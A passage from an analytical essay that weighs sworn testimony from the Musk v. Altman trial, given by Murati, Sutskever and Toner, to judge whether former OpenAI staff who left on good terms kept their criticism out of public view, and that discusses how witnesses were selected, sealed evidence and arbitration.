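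Murati left four months after OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Unless she negotiated special terms, a contract does not explain why she had not told the story under her own name. She was building her own AI company, and a public quarrel with Altman would have done little to help it. Her 2024 statements were also narrower than they sounded, since she could have had a productive partnership with Altman even if he had once misled her.

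Toner's public account closely matches her sworn one. She was a director, not an employee, and after the board crisis she had no job at OpenAI and, as far as is known, no equity in it. Three people are too few to prove a rule, but the two who had built careers at the company were the ones who had kept their criticism out of public view. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person", that there had been misunderstandings, and that he had not tried to deceive the board.

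### What a trial leaves out

Witnesses who are summoned can't choose whether to appear, but lawyers choose whom to summon. Musk's lawyers wanted to damage Altman's credibility, and *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) describes how they confronted him in cross-examination with testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner. They had no reason to look for a mid-level engineer who thought the safety reviews were fine. OpenAI's side called people with a stake in the company, including its president, Greg Brockman. Both sides chose witnesses who might help them win, so the testimony is not a representative sample of insiders' views.

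Musk also had an interest in the outcome. He wanted tens of billions of dollars and the removal of Altman and Brockman, while OpenAI said he was trying to undermine a competitor of his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His interest affected which questions the witnesses had to answer, but it does not make their answers false.

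Courts can also keep evidence sealed. Before the trial, the court released thousands of pages from the case, but techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* notes that they included only parts of the 2025 depositions. If Musk and OpenAI had settled that year, the public might never have seen even those parts. Ordinary employees' disputes are less likely to reach open court because OpenAI's exit agreement sent most of them to private arbitration.

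The subject of the lawsuit limited the evidence further. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI had broken obligations related to its nonprofit mission. The skipped review came up because it was relevant to Altman's honesty, and nobody had to establish whether the model was safe. The central events also took place in 2023. A verdict for either side would not show outsiders whether Murati's account of the review was right, or how OpenAI reviewed its models by 2026.

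Even so, the trial produced specific details that most resignation statements lacked. Leike, Brundage, Coxon and Robinson mainly offered judgements, while Murati had to describe a particular conversation about a particular review. Confidentiality agreements usually keep that kind of detail out of the newspapers.

### How the claim fares

The sworn evidence is the best support for the idea that people who left on good terms are missing from the public record of criticism. Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI with kind words, but their serious complaints became public under their names only through legal proceedings. Their cases, together with those of the critics of spring 2024 who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, suggest that people who left on good terms were withholding criticism. These cases do not show how common this was, because Musk's lawyers had sought out people with complaints.

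Some people have criticised AI companies without a bitter exit or a large sacrifice. Brundage and Kalinowski criticised OpenAI politely, and neither is known to have lost anything for speaking. Turner criticised Google while he still worked there. Schulman, by contrast, publicly defended OpenAI when he left.

These cases cannot show whether bad departures are *over*represented among public speakers, because AI companies do not publish the percentage of departing employees who were dismissed. Suppose that dismissed people made up a sixth of all public speakers. If they were 5% of the people who left, their share of speakers would be more than three times their share of departures. If they were 30%, it would be little more than half. Claims about cost face the same difficulty because severance payments are unknown and settlements are private.

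Outsiders can count all of OpenAI's founders because their names were public before any of them spoke out. When Schulman left in August 2024, Fortune reported that only three of the 11 remained. Of the eight who had left, only Musk had become a persistent public critic. The trial added Sutskever, bringing the count to two. Founders are richer and more prominent than other former employees, so the ratio will not apply to those employees, but confidential interviews with everyone who left an ordinary team would show how many of those who stayed quiet had complaints.
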